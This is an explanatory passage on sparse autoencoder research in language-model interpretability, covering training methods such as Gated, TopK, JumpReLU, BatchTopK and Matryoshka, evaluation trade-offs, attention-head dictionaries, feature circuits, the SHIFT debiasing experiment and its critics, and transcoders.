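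In its April 2024 bulletin, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in all of mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team, which had hired 10 people during 2023. The estimate leaves out trainees and probably most people living on short grants, who made up many of the newcomers. Together with the forum count, it suggests that more people were trying the method than the field had permanent jobs for.

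Later staffing estimates don't count sparse autoencoder work separately either. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates between 30 and 60 full-time equivalents in a neighbouring category, the use of lighter tools such as probes and steering on practical safety problems. The category is loose, since the people it lists as examples include the philosopher David Chalmers. MATS cohort sizes would not help much, because the programme takes trainees in many areas of AI safety.

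Claims about how much of the field worked on sparse autoencoders are impressions. In 2025 a forum commenter who claimed no inside knowledge put the share at half of mechanistic interpretability, without a count. Nanda, who was better placed to judge, called sparse autoencoders "a big focus" of recent work in the abstract for *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a talk at a NeurIPS workshop that December. His team also relied on judgement about where people's time had gone when it later concluded that the field had over-invested.

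The record of published papers extends almost two years beyond the copy of the forum list. Lamsiyah and colleagues searched for studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing up to 12 October 2026. They collected 199 records, merged the duplicates, and kept 138 studies: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. They caution against reading these counts as a growth curve. They date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts for 2025. The September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is dated 2024. The search also concentrated on 2024 to 2026 and excluded work on images alone or on biology.

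Even so, 66 studies with eleven weeks of the year left suggest that not everyone had dropped the method. Part of the explanation is that different people were writing about it. The forum posts came largely from people close to the AI safety community, while the survey drew mainly on academic conferences, including those in computational linguistics, where the uses were often new. The survey includes no studies of speech or of models that combine text with other media from 2023 or 2024, but it has one from 2025 and 11 from 2026.

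## The search for better training methods

People who trained sparse autoencoders with the 2023 recipe kept finding that many latents never fired and that the rest gave values that were too low. From April 2024, laboratories and newcomers published a series of training methods to fix these problems. They ranked the methods mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given L0.

### Dead latents and shrinkage

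A latent is dead when its input to the ReLU is negative on every token. A small change in its weights then leaves the ReLU's output at zero, so training gets no signal about how to improve it. A dead latent uses computing power but adds nothing to the reconstruction. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI study behind the GPT-4 dictionary, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions.

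Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means restarting them from fresh weights at intervals during training. OpenAI's team made two changes instead. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder with rows and columns swapped, so that each latent begins by responding to its own direction. They also added a small term to the loss that, at each step, trained the dead latents with the highest readings to rebuild the part of the activation that the reconstruction had missed. In their largest dictionary, 7% of the 16 million latents were dead, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

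Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose one feature is present at size 1, and one latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's value is c, the squared error is (1 − c)² and the penalty is αc. With α = 0.2:

L(c) = (1 − c)² + 0.2c

The slope of this curve is −2(1 − c) + 0.2, which is zero at c = 0.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, while the loss at the correct value, c = 1, is 0.2. The minimum is therefore at the wrong value, even though c = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with α = 1, where the best value is only ½.

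The best value for a feature of size s is s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. At α = 0.2, a feature of size 1 loses a tenth of its value, one of size 0.2 loses half, and any below 0.1 becomes zero.

An obvious repair for shrinkage is to scale the values back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google froze the directions of an ordinary autoencoder and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little, and they concluded that most of their own method's gain came from learning better directions. OpenAI's team kept the set of active latents on each token and solved for the values that would best rebuild the activation, which closed only part of the gap to their new method.

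In a ReLU autoencoder, the bias that silences the wrong latents also weakens the right ones. In the earlier example of two directions 60 degrees apart, a bias of −½ is enough to silence the neighbour's latent, but it also cuts the true one from 1 to ½. A threshold works better because it sets readings below, say, 0.6 to zero and leaves higher readings unchanged. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders each apply some version of this idea.

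### Three methods from the laboratories

The Gated autoencoder, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in April 2024, splits the encoder's work in two. One part decides which latents are on, and the other decides how large their values are:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

c = [1 where π > 0, otherwise 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The penalty applies only to the gate's readings, π, so it no longer pushes down the values that the decoder uses. The on/off switch creates a problem, though, because a tiny change in π almost never flips it, and training therefore gets no gradient through it. The team added a third term to the loss to get around this:

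L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction, made from the gate's positive readings with a frozen copy of the decoder. This term trains the gate to detect the features that matter for reconstructing x. The extra reconstruction increases the compute per training step by up to 50%, so the team compared each Gated autoencoder with an ordinary one with 50% more latents.

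"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reported that at many of the sites tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, a Gated autoencoder needed half as many active features per token (L0) as a standard one to recover the same share of the loss. This was the clearest gain reported for any of the new training methods.

OpenAI's TopK autoencoder followed in June. It drops the penalty altogether. The encoder keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero:

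c = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK has no sparsity penalty to cause shrinkage, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of searching for the α that produces it. On GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU at the same L0 and about as accurately as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

Fixing k also made a scaling study practical, since the team could vary the number of latents, n, while holding sparsity still. For GPT-4 they fitted this formula to the error:

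error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With k = 32, the formula gives about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on n and is about 0.20 at k = 32. If the fit holds, even an arbitrarily large dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activations unexplained at this k. Gao and colleagues suggested that some of this remainder may be unstructured noise or another kind of structure.

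The improvement also required much more computing. The number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of latents, so 16 times as many latents need about six times as many tokens. Each token takes more computing with a larger dictionary. If the computing per token grows in proportion to n, training with 16 times as many latents takes close to 100 times the computing.

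In July the Google team published a third method, JumpReLU, in Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. Each latent gets its own learned threshold θ:

c = π where π > θ, otherwise 0

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (number of active latents)

The penalty now counts active latents instead of adding up their values. In the one-feature example, the loss becomes (1 − c)² + 0.2 for any positive c, which is smallest at c = 1, the correct value.

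Researchers had wanted this loss all along, but its thresholds are hard to train. On a single token, a slight change in θ changes the count only if the reading is right at the threshold. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly. Raising θ switches the latent off on the few tokens where its reading was just above the threshold, which removes a penalty of α each time but loses some accuracy. The team estimated the net effect from readings in a narrow window around θ and used the estimate as the gradient.

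"Jumping Ahead" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU was consistently more accurate than Gated and equal to TopK or slightly better. The paper fairly calls it "a mild improvement" over prevailing methods. Google's free Gemma Scope dictionaries, released the same month, use JumpReLU.

### What newcomers contributed

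The laboratories took their activation functions from earlier work. TopK autoencoders date from a 2013 paper, and the name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending image classifiers and other networks against adversarial attacks. Some competing methods came from independent researchers.

Glen Taggart's ProLU, which appeared by April 2024, three months before *Jumping Ahead*, uses the same thresholded function as JumpReLU. The Gated team thanked Taggart in their acknowledgements, since his parallel work made them more confident in their results. But Taggart lacked a good way to train the function. ProLU estimated the gradient differently and did not address the problems of the L1 penalty, and it performed worse than both Gated and TopK in OpenAI's comparison.

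Square-root penalties were a smaller change, replacing c with √c in the penalty. In the one-feature example, with α still at 0.2, the best value of c rises from 0.9 to about 0.95, so shrinkage roughly halves. The square-root penalty also discourages splitting a feature between latents. L1 penalizes two latents at ½ the same as one latent at 1, but the square-root penalty is 41% higher for the pair.

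Much of an activation depends only on the current token, so tokenized autoencoders add a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. This leaves the latents free to describe the context. The method did not become standard. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 variants of the basic design, and tokenized autoencoders are not among them.

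BatchTopK did catch on. Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher, and Patrick Leask, of Durham University, developed it with Neel Nanda and with support from MATS. TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, whether the token is simple or complicated, a limitation OpenAI's team had listed themselves. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch of n tokens, keeping the n × k largest activations, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

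Suppose, for example, that k = 2 and that one token has readings of 5, 4 and 3 while another has 1 and 0.1, all along perpendicular directions. TopK keeps two readings from each token, so it drops the 3 and has a squared error of 9. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings across both tokens, so it drops only the 0.1 and has a squared error of 0.01. In the trained autoencoders, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.

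After training, a token's latents should not depend on which other tokens share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore measure the smallest activation kept in a typical batch and use it as a single fixed threshold for all latents, which turns the trained autoencoder into a JumpReLU autoencoder.

BatchTopK outperformed TopK at equal sparsity on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it reconstructed the activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but its reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only at k = 16. The BatchTopK paper also argued that the method is more convenient because researchers can choose L0 directly, whereas JumpReLU needs a compute-intensive search. This advantage is limited, because *Jumping Ahead* had already described a version of the JumpReLU penalty that targets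 a chosen L0.

BatchTopK was still in use two years later. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to train all its autoencoders, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability for AI safety, presents it together with the JumpReLU threshold at the end.

Switch autoencoders, from Anish Mudide and co-authors, aim to reduce computation by dividing the dictionary among several smaller autoencoders. A router sends each activation to one of them, so most of the dictionary is unused on any given token. OpenAI's paper had described this kind of approach as promising because it would make much larger dictionaries practical.

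Matryoshka autoencoders respond to feature splitting and to a related fault, feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a specialised latent already covers the case. Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda presented a remedy at ICML in 2025. They order the latents and require several nested groups to rebuild the activation without help from the rest:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

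Here x̂₁ uses only a small first group of latents, x̂₂ uses a larger group that contains the first, and the last term uses the whole dictionary. Because the first group must reconstruct the input by itself, it learns broad features and is less likely to leave gaps for the later latents to fill. This reduces accuracy somewhat. In Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of eight measures but were slightly behind on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

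| Method | Origin | How it limits active latents | Accuracy at equal L0, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, April 2024 | Google DeepMind | separate on/off gate | same loss recovered with half the L0 of ReLU at many sites |
| TopK, June 2024 | OpenAI | k largest on each token | better than ReLU, similar to Gated |
| JumpReLU, July 2024 | Google DeepMind | learned threshold per latent | better than Gated, equal to TopK or slightly better |
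| BatchTopK, December 2024 | independent and MATS | n × k largest in a batch | better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU |
| Matryoshka, 2025 | mostly junior researchers | nested groups must each rebuild x | slightly worse |

After Gated, each new method beat its predecessor by less. Some of Gated's lead may also have been achievable by pruning weakly active latents from ordinary autoencoders after training, as the Gated paper acknowledges. Ordinary autoencoders have many of these latents, which raise L0 and add little. OpenAI's team found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a low penalty and applying a threshold afterwards was sometimes better than training it with a higher penalty.

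### Why everyone optimised the same curve

All of these papers compare methods with the same graph. Researchers train autoencoders with each method at several sparsity levels, plot accuracy against L0, and see which curve is better. Making the graph takes little compute. To measure L0 and the effect on the model's predictions for one autoencoder, the JumpReLU team ran Gemma on about 2 million tokens of text. The graph also needs no human judges, and two groups that use the same model and layer can compare their curves directly.

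Readability ratings could have detected a collapse in quality, but the samples were too small to rank methods that differed slightly, so researchers ranked them by the accuracy curve. For *Jumping Ahead*, five raters gave 405 ratings across 81 autoencoders, or five per autoencoder, and the three methods scored similarly. The Gated study collected 342 ratings, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, which supported only the claim that they were at least comparable.

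Gao and colleagues write that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is not the end goal, and they give a case in which this measure fails completely. A dictionary with k = 1 and an unlimited number of latents, one for every possible activation, would be only a lookup table, yet it would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible score.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also used other measures, which disagreed with one another. One checked whether single latents matched 61 known concepts, such as sentiment or language. Another tested how well simple text patterns predicted when a latent fired. Raising k improved the first and worsened the second, at least until k approached the width of the activation.

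Researchers could also measure an autoencoder's accuracy in different ways. When OpenAI's team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, the usual formula gave a loss recovered of 98.2%. The team thought it more informative to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss, which came to 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

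### When good reconstruction hides wrong features

On artificial data, researchers can check the directions a sparse autoencoder learns against the true ones, as Conjecture did in 2022, but they can't do this on a real language model. Later work on artificial data found that an autoencoder could reconstruct its input accurately without learning the true directions.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder trained at the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. This conflicts with the usual reading of the standard graph, in which every point on the curve is a legitimate compromise and the choice of L0 is a matter of taste. In a related result, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses theory and a toy set of 20 features to show that ordinary sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all the features unless those features are extremely sparse.

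The conference paper *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) tests how many of 128 known features an autoencoder can recover from activations of 42 numbers each. Half of the activations combine three features and half combine 20. The autoencoder has 8,192 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if at least one latent's direction has a similarity of 0.9 or more with it. Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise the experiment in their survey.

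| k | Share of true features that TopK recovered |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98.4% |
| 30 | 24.2% |
| 50 | 23.4% |

Raising k, the number of active latents, from 20 to 30 lost three-quarters of the features. Reconstruction accuracy would be a poor way to detect this loss, because it normally improves as more latents are active. At k = 50, more latents are active than the activation has dimensions, so the autoencoder can in principle reconstruct almost any activation from meaningless directions.

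For the same reason, the size of the effect can't be assumed to carry over to language models. An activation with 20 features in 42 dimensions is hardly sparse, and a k of 30 is 71% of the width. The largest k that Bussmann and colleagues tried on GPT-2 Small was 64, about a twelfth of its 768 dimensions. In a sparser test, reported in the June 2025 preprint of the same paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) combined three features at a time out of 4,096 in activations of 128 dimensions, and TopK recovered nearly all of the features. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should care more about whether repeated training runs find the same features, also reports high consistency for TopK on artificial data.

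Chen and colleagues propose a replacement, Group Bias Adaptation, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a target frequency. They had noticed that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it fires about as often as the feature occurs, so they give different groups of latents different targets. They describe the method as tuning-free. In the later experiment, where each feature occurs in about 9% of activations, the method recovered every feature with targets from 0.1% to 50%, but only 3.9% of them with targets from 0.1% to 1%, a range that excludes the true frequency.

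## Attention heads and feature circuits: explaining model behaviour

A more accurate dictionary matters only if it helps someone explain what a model does, and in early 2024 several newcomers began using their dictionaries to do this. One group examined the attention layers of GPT-2 Small head by head. Another traced individual behaviours through a model as chains of latents, then changed those behaviours by removing some of the latents.

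### Dictionaries for attention layers

Each attention layer has several heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers had identified the functions of some of them, such as copying from the previous token, but many heads seemed to do several unrelated things, which made them as hard to interpret as polysemantic neurons.

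In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the outputs of attention heads. Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and Joseph Bloom were independent researchers, and MATS paid for part of the work. Neel Nanda suggested the project and supervised it with Arthur Conmy. According to LessWrong's list, the first results were posted on 16 January 2024, with further posts in February, March and June.

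Each head in GPT-2 Small outputs 64 numbers per token. The model joins the 12 lists from a layer into one list of 768 numbers, and multiplies it by a weight matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The team trained on the joined list, before the multiplication, because the position of a number there still shows which head produced it. A latent's direction therefore splits into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

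share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

Here dₖ is head k's slice of the direction. If the slice has length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and zero for the rest, the shares are 57% and 43%. These shares are the same for every text. To see what happened on a particular token, the team split the latent's encoder reading into one term per head, then split each term by the token from which the head had copied.

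The autoencoders for GPT-2 Small used between 3 and 21 latents per token and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss, depending on the layer. Kissane picked 30 latents at random from each layer, leaving out dead ones, and judged from their dashboards whether they had a clear meaning. On average 80% did, with layers ranging from 60% to 97%. A score of 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true share from about 61% to 92%, so small differences between layers mean little. The overall average, from 360 latents, is more reliable, although Kissane was rating autoencoders he had trained himself. For one layer of Gemma-2B, a much larger model, the share was 66%.

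Many of the latents concern induction, in which a model continues a repeated passage the way it went before. In a small two-layer model, the team found a latent that fires on the second "black" in a text that contained "blackboard" earlier, and raises the probability of "board". They searched a million tokens for places where they expected this latent to fire but it didn't, and found 68. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because a different repetition was more likely.

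### Every head in GPT-2 Small

For the March post, *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs So You Don't Have To*, Krzyzanowski read the dashboards of the ten latents with the largest share from each of the 144 heads. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly dealt with single words and word pairs. Those in layers 4 to 9 dealt with more abstract patterns, such as phrases that give reasons, and those in the last layer returned mainly to grammar.

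All ten latents were closely related for only 14 heads, so the team estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one reader looking at ten latents could easily miss what unites them, so they checked one case without the autoencoders. The latents for head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps to complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. The team built a set of texts for each job and disabled the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Disabling 10.2 harmed performance most on both sets.

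The survey also helped with the older question of why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The latents for 5.1 tended to fire only when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier passage. On random repeated tokens, 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the correct position after a one-token match, and over 0.7 after longer matches. Head 5.5 already put 0.7 there after one token. The team then altered real text containing longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention on the correct position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

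In both cases, researchers used the dictionary to form a hypothesis and then tested it with ordinary experiments. The findings are more trustworthy than most claims about latents because they rest on those experiments, and would stand even if the autoencoders turned out to be badly flawed. It is unclear how much the dictionaries helped, since nobody timed a researcher looking for the same facts without them.

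### The missing piece of a known circuit

Indirect object identification is the name-completion test that Cunningham and colleagues had also used. Given "After John and Mary sat down, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where a last group of heads pays less attention to "John" and copies "Mary". Part of the information was a signal about the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues could not work out what form it took and left the question to later research.

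Kissane's team rewrote layer 5's attention output as latents plus the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank. Three latents stood out, and according to their dashboards, they fire on a repeated word that earlier appeared just before or just after "and". The team proposed that the position signal is whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "John and Mary".

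They tested this by running the model on the original sentence while replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those layers' outputs on an altered sentence. One alteration changed both names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions of "John", but kept the order around "and". The model retained 93% of the score gap, where 0% is the gap that remains after replacing those outputs with zeros. The other alteration changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

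The comparison is good evidence that the word "and" matters more than absolute or relative position. The remaining 43% may mean either that something else contributes or that the model treats "alongside" a little like "and". Keith Wynroe had independently noticed something similar, and another group found "and" latents on this task. The result adds to what was known about a widely studied circuit, but it concerns one sentence pattern in a model of about 100 million parameters. Kissane and colleagues note that their method does not explain how heads choose which tokens to attend to.

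### Error nodes and circuits made of latents

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a given behaviour. Wang's circuit consisted of whole heads. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, posted in March 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues instead built circuits from latents. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller had released the Pythia-70M dictionaries a few months earlier. They worked on the paper with Can Rager, an independent researcher living on a Manifund grant, and three others at universities.

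Reconstruction error is an obstacle to any such circuit, because latents alone would describe a damaged model. Marks and colleagues kept the part that the autoencoder missed:

x = x̂ + ε

The activation x equals the reconstruction x̂, a sum of latents, plus the error term ε. Because the sum is exact, replacing x with it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Each latent and each error term becomes a node in a graph of causes and effects. In Pythia-70M, each error term is a list of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret, and the error terms accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations.

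According to agarriga, the latents describe a circuit well if its error nodes have little influence, and an important error node means the dictionary has missed something. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits from better autoencoders, and they suggested using this share to test an autoencoder's quality.

Keeping the error term also matters when researchers edit a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the edit as

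x′ = x + Mᵀ(c′ − c)

where c′ holds the changed latent values and Mᵀ is the decoder. This adds only the difference that the edit makes. A researcher who replaced x with a new reconstruction would throw away ε as well, and could not tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the damage.

To find out which nodes matter for a behaviour, the team needed pairs of inputs and a score. For the agreement of verbs with their subjects, one pair is "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the score m is log P("are") − log P("is"). A node's effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the node takes the value it has on "The teachers":

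effect = m("The teacher", with node set to its "teachers" value) − m("The teacher")

Doing this for every node would take a separate run for each, and there are hundreds of thousands of latents. The team estimated all the effects together from the slope of m with respect to each node:

effect ≈ slope × (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher")

If a latent for plural nouns is 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and m rises by 0.4 per unit of the latent, the estimated effect is 1.2. This straight-line estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so the team averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. They then discarded every node whose effect fell below a threshold and repeated the procedure for the connections between nodes.

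### How much the circuits explained

The team measured a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and checking how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

In a feature circuit, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's skill at verb agreement, measured against a baseline with every node set to its average. A circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reach half. The later version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, adds Gemma 2 2B. In that model, about 500 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 50,000 neurons were needed for half.

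The comparison favours the latents, because one error node carries as many numbers as a whole layer's activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and plot circuits without error nodes as well. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream did severe damage, while removing those for attention and MLP layers did less. Some researchers dispute that neurons are such a poor unit, for example in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

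Circuits small enough for a person to read explained much less of the model's behaviour. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", the team raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M. Those nodes had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuit makes sense. Some latents detect whether "girls" is singular or plural and directly favour the matching verb. Others detect where the clause "that the teacher sees" begins and ends, and carry the noun's number across it.

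The same procedure can run with almost no human input. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted a large text collection into thousands of groups whose examples call for similar predictions, and computed a circuit for each group. One group consisted of counting sequences, and its circuit has two mechanisms. Some latents detect that a sequence is counting upwards, while others recognise a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copy the 3, from which the model predicts 4. They describe evaluating circuits in bulk as an open problem.

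A successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample from Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors, in which a direction combined two parts. One tracked the concept but had no influence on the output, and the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction changed the model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. Conversely, removing a route the model does use can have no effect if a second route leads to the same answer.

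### SHIFT: removing a cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to show that circuits could have practical uses. In their Pythia-70M test, a classifier reads a short biography and decides whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so gender predicts the label perfectly. Nothing in the labels shows that profession is the intended answer.

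1. Train a simple classifier on the model's activations, using the biased biographies.
2. Compute the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. It contained 67 latents.
3. Read the dashboard of each latent and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. The team judged that 55 did not, among them latents that promote words associated with women.
4. Set those 55 latents to zero.
5. Retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the latents still at zero. This step is optional.

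The team then scored the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They measured how often its output matched the person's profession and how often it matched the person's gender (ideally 50%). The "worst group" is whichever of the four the classifier got wrong most often.

| | Pythia-70M: profession | gender | worst group | Gemma 2 2B: profession | gender | worst group |
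|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random latents at zero | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

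The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data from the start. The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only scores for how closely a biography matches each of a list of named concepts. It beat SHIFT on Gemma before retraining but not after. The team gave up on running SHIFT with neurons because hardly any were readable enough to judge. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons most tied to gender, the Pythia classifier reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession and 41.5% for the worst group.

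### The objection: delete the words

Gender in these biographies is mostly visible in single words such as "she" and "Mr". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, shows how much this simplifies the task. Ten of the 55 latents came from the dictionary for the embedding, the model's first step, which turns each token into an activation independently of the others. Setting only those ten to zero gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% for the worst group, nearly as good as zeroing all 55. Setting only the other 45 to zero gave 84% and 58.5%.

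A much cruder method, which needs no sparse autoencoder, did as well as SHIFT. The post's author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies, trained an ordinary classifier on layer 1 of Pythia-70M, and reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% for the worst group. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, against 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. But anyone who wants a fair classifier can choose the layer, so the objection holds. The post's author blames the dataset rather than SHIFT, and asks for tests on concepts that matter for safety, such as whether a model is being deceptive.

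Marks accepted the main criticism in a comment. He argued that the experiment still showed that SHIFT works as intended, because setting latents to zero could have left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the bias, and it did not. But the experiment no longer showed an advantage over simple alternatives. He also worried that SHIFT might have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. He called the evidence that it works more widely very weak and said that only further tests could settle the question.

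Marks defended the underlying idea in the comments on a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. He argued that the achievement was removing a known cue without any labelled examples that separate it from the real task, and said he knew of almost no other technique that could do this. Deleting words also works without such examples, but only when the cue sits in particular words. Marks gave the harder example of a model that might be reporting either what it takes to be true or what it expects people to believe. No list of words separates the two, and labelled examples that do are difficult to collect if they usually agree. Another commenter doubted that this situation would arise in practice, because the effort that goes into interpretability could go into collecting better data.

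Shan and Mueller (2026) later studied how Gemma-2-9B associates demographic groups with names, professions and levels of education. Removing selected latents reduced the model's bias without making it worse at recognising the groups. Deleting the words that identify the groups would have made it worse at recognising them.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

Both projects had trouble with MLP layers. Kissane and colleagues released a tool that follows a signal back from one attention layer to another, but it could not pass through an MLP, whose output is not a simple sum of contributions from its input. Marks and colleagues handled MLPs with gradients, which hold only for the specific text being analysed. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the difficulty with a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent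 on one sentence. From that sentence alone, a researcher cannot tell whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution was the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and, instead of reproducing it, learns to produce the layer's output, using only a few latents at a time:

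L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖c‖₁

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output, c holds its latent values, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct contribution of a latent i to a latent j in a later layer, on the same token, has a simple form:

contribution = cᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The value cᵢ depends on the text, but the overlap between latent i's decoder direction dᵢ and latent j's encoder direction eⱼ is fixed once training ends. If the overlap is 0.3 and latent i has the value 2, it adds 0.6 to latent j's input. The 0.3 describes how the two connect in general, even though latent i adds nothing on texts where it is off. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same idea to the model's vocabulary, multiplying a latent's encoder direction by the embedding of every token. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk",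 "chenko" and "kowski", so they could tell that it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones, without reading any example texts.

To check whether transcoder latents were harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder latents, the team mixed 50 of each, all trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and rated them without knowing which was which. They found 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents interpretable, a difference too small to matter. Sixteen of the interpretable autoencoder latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six from the transcoder. The drawback of a transcoder is that it imitates the MLP, so it can give similar outputs without computing them in the same way.

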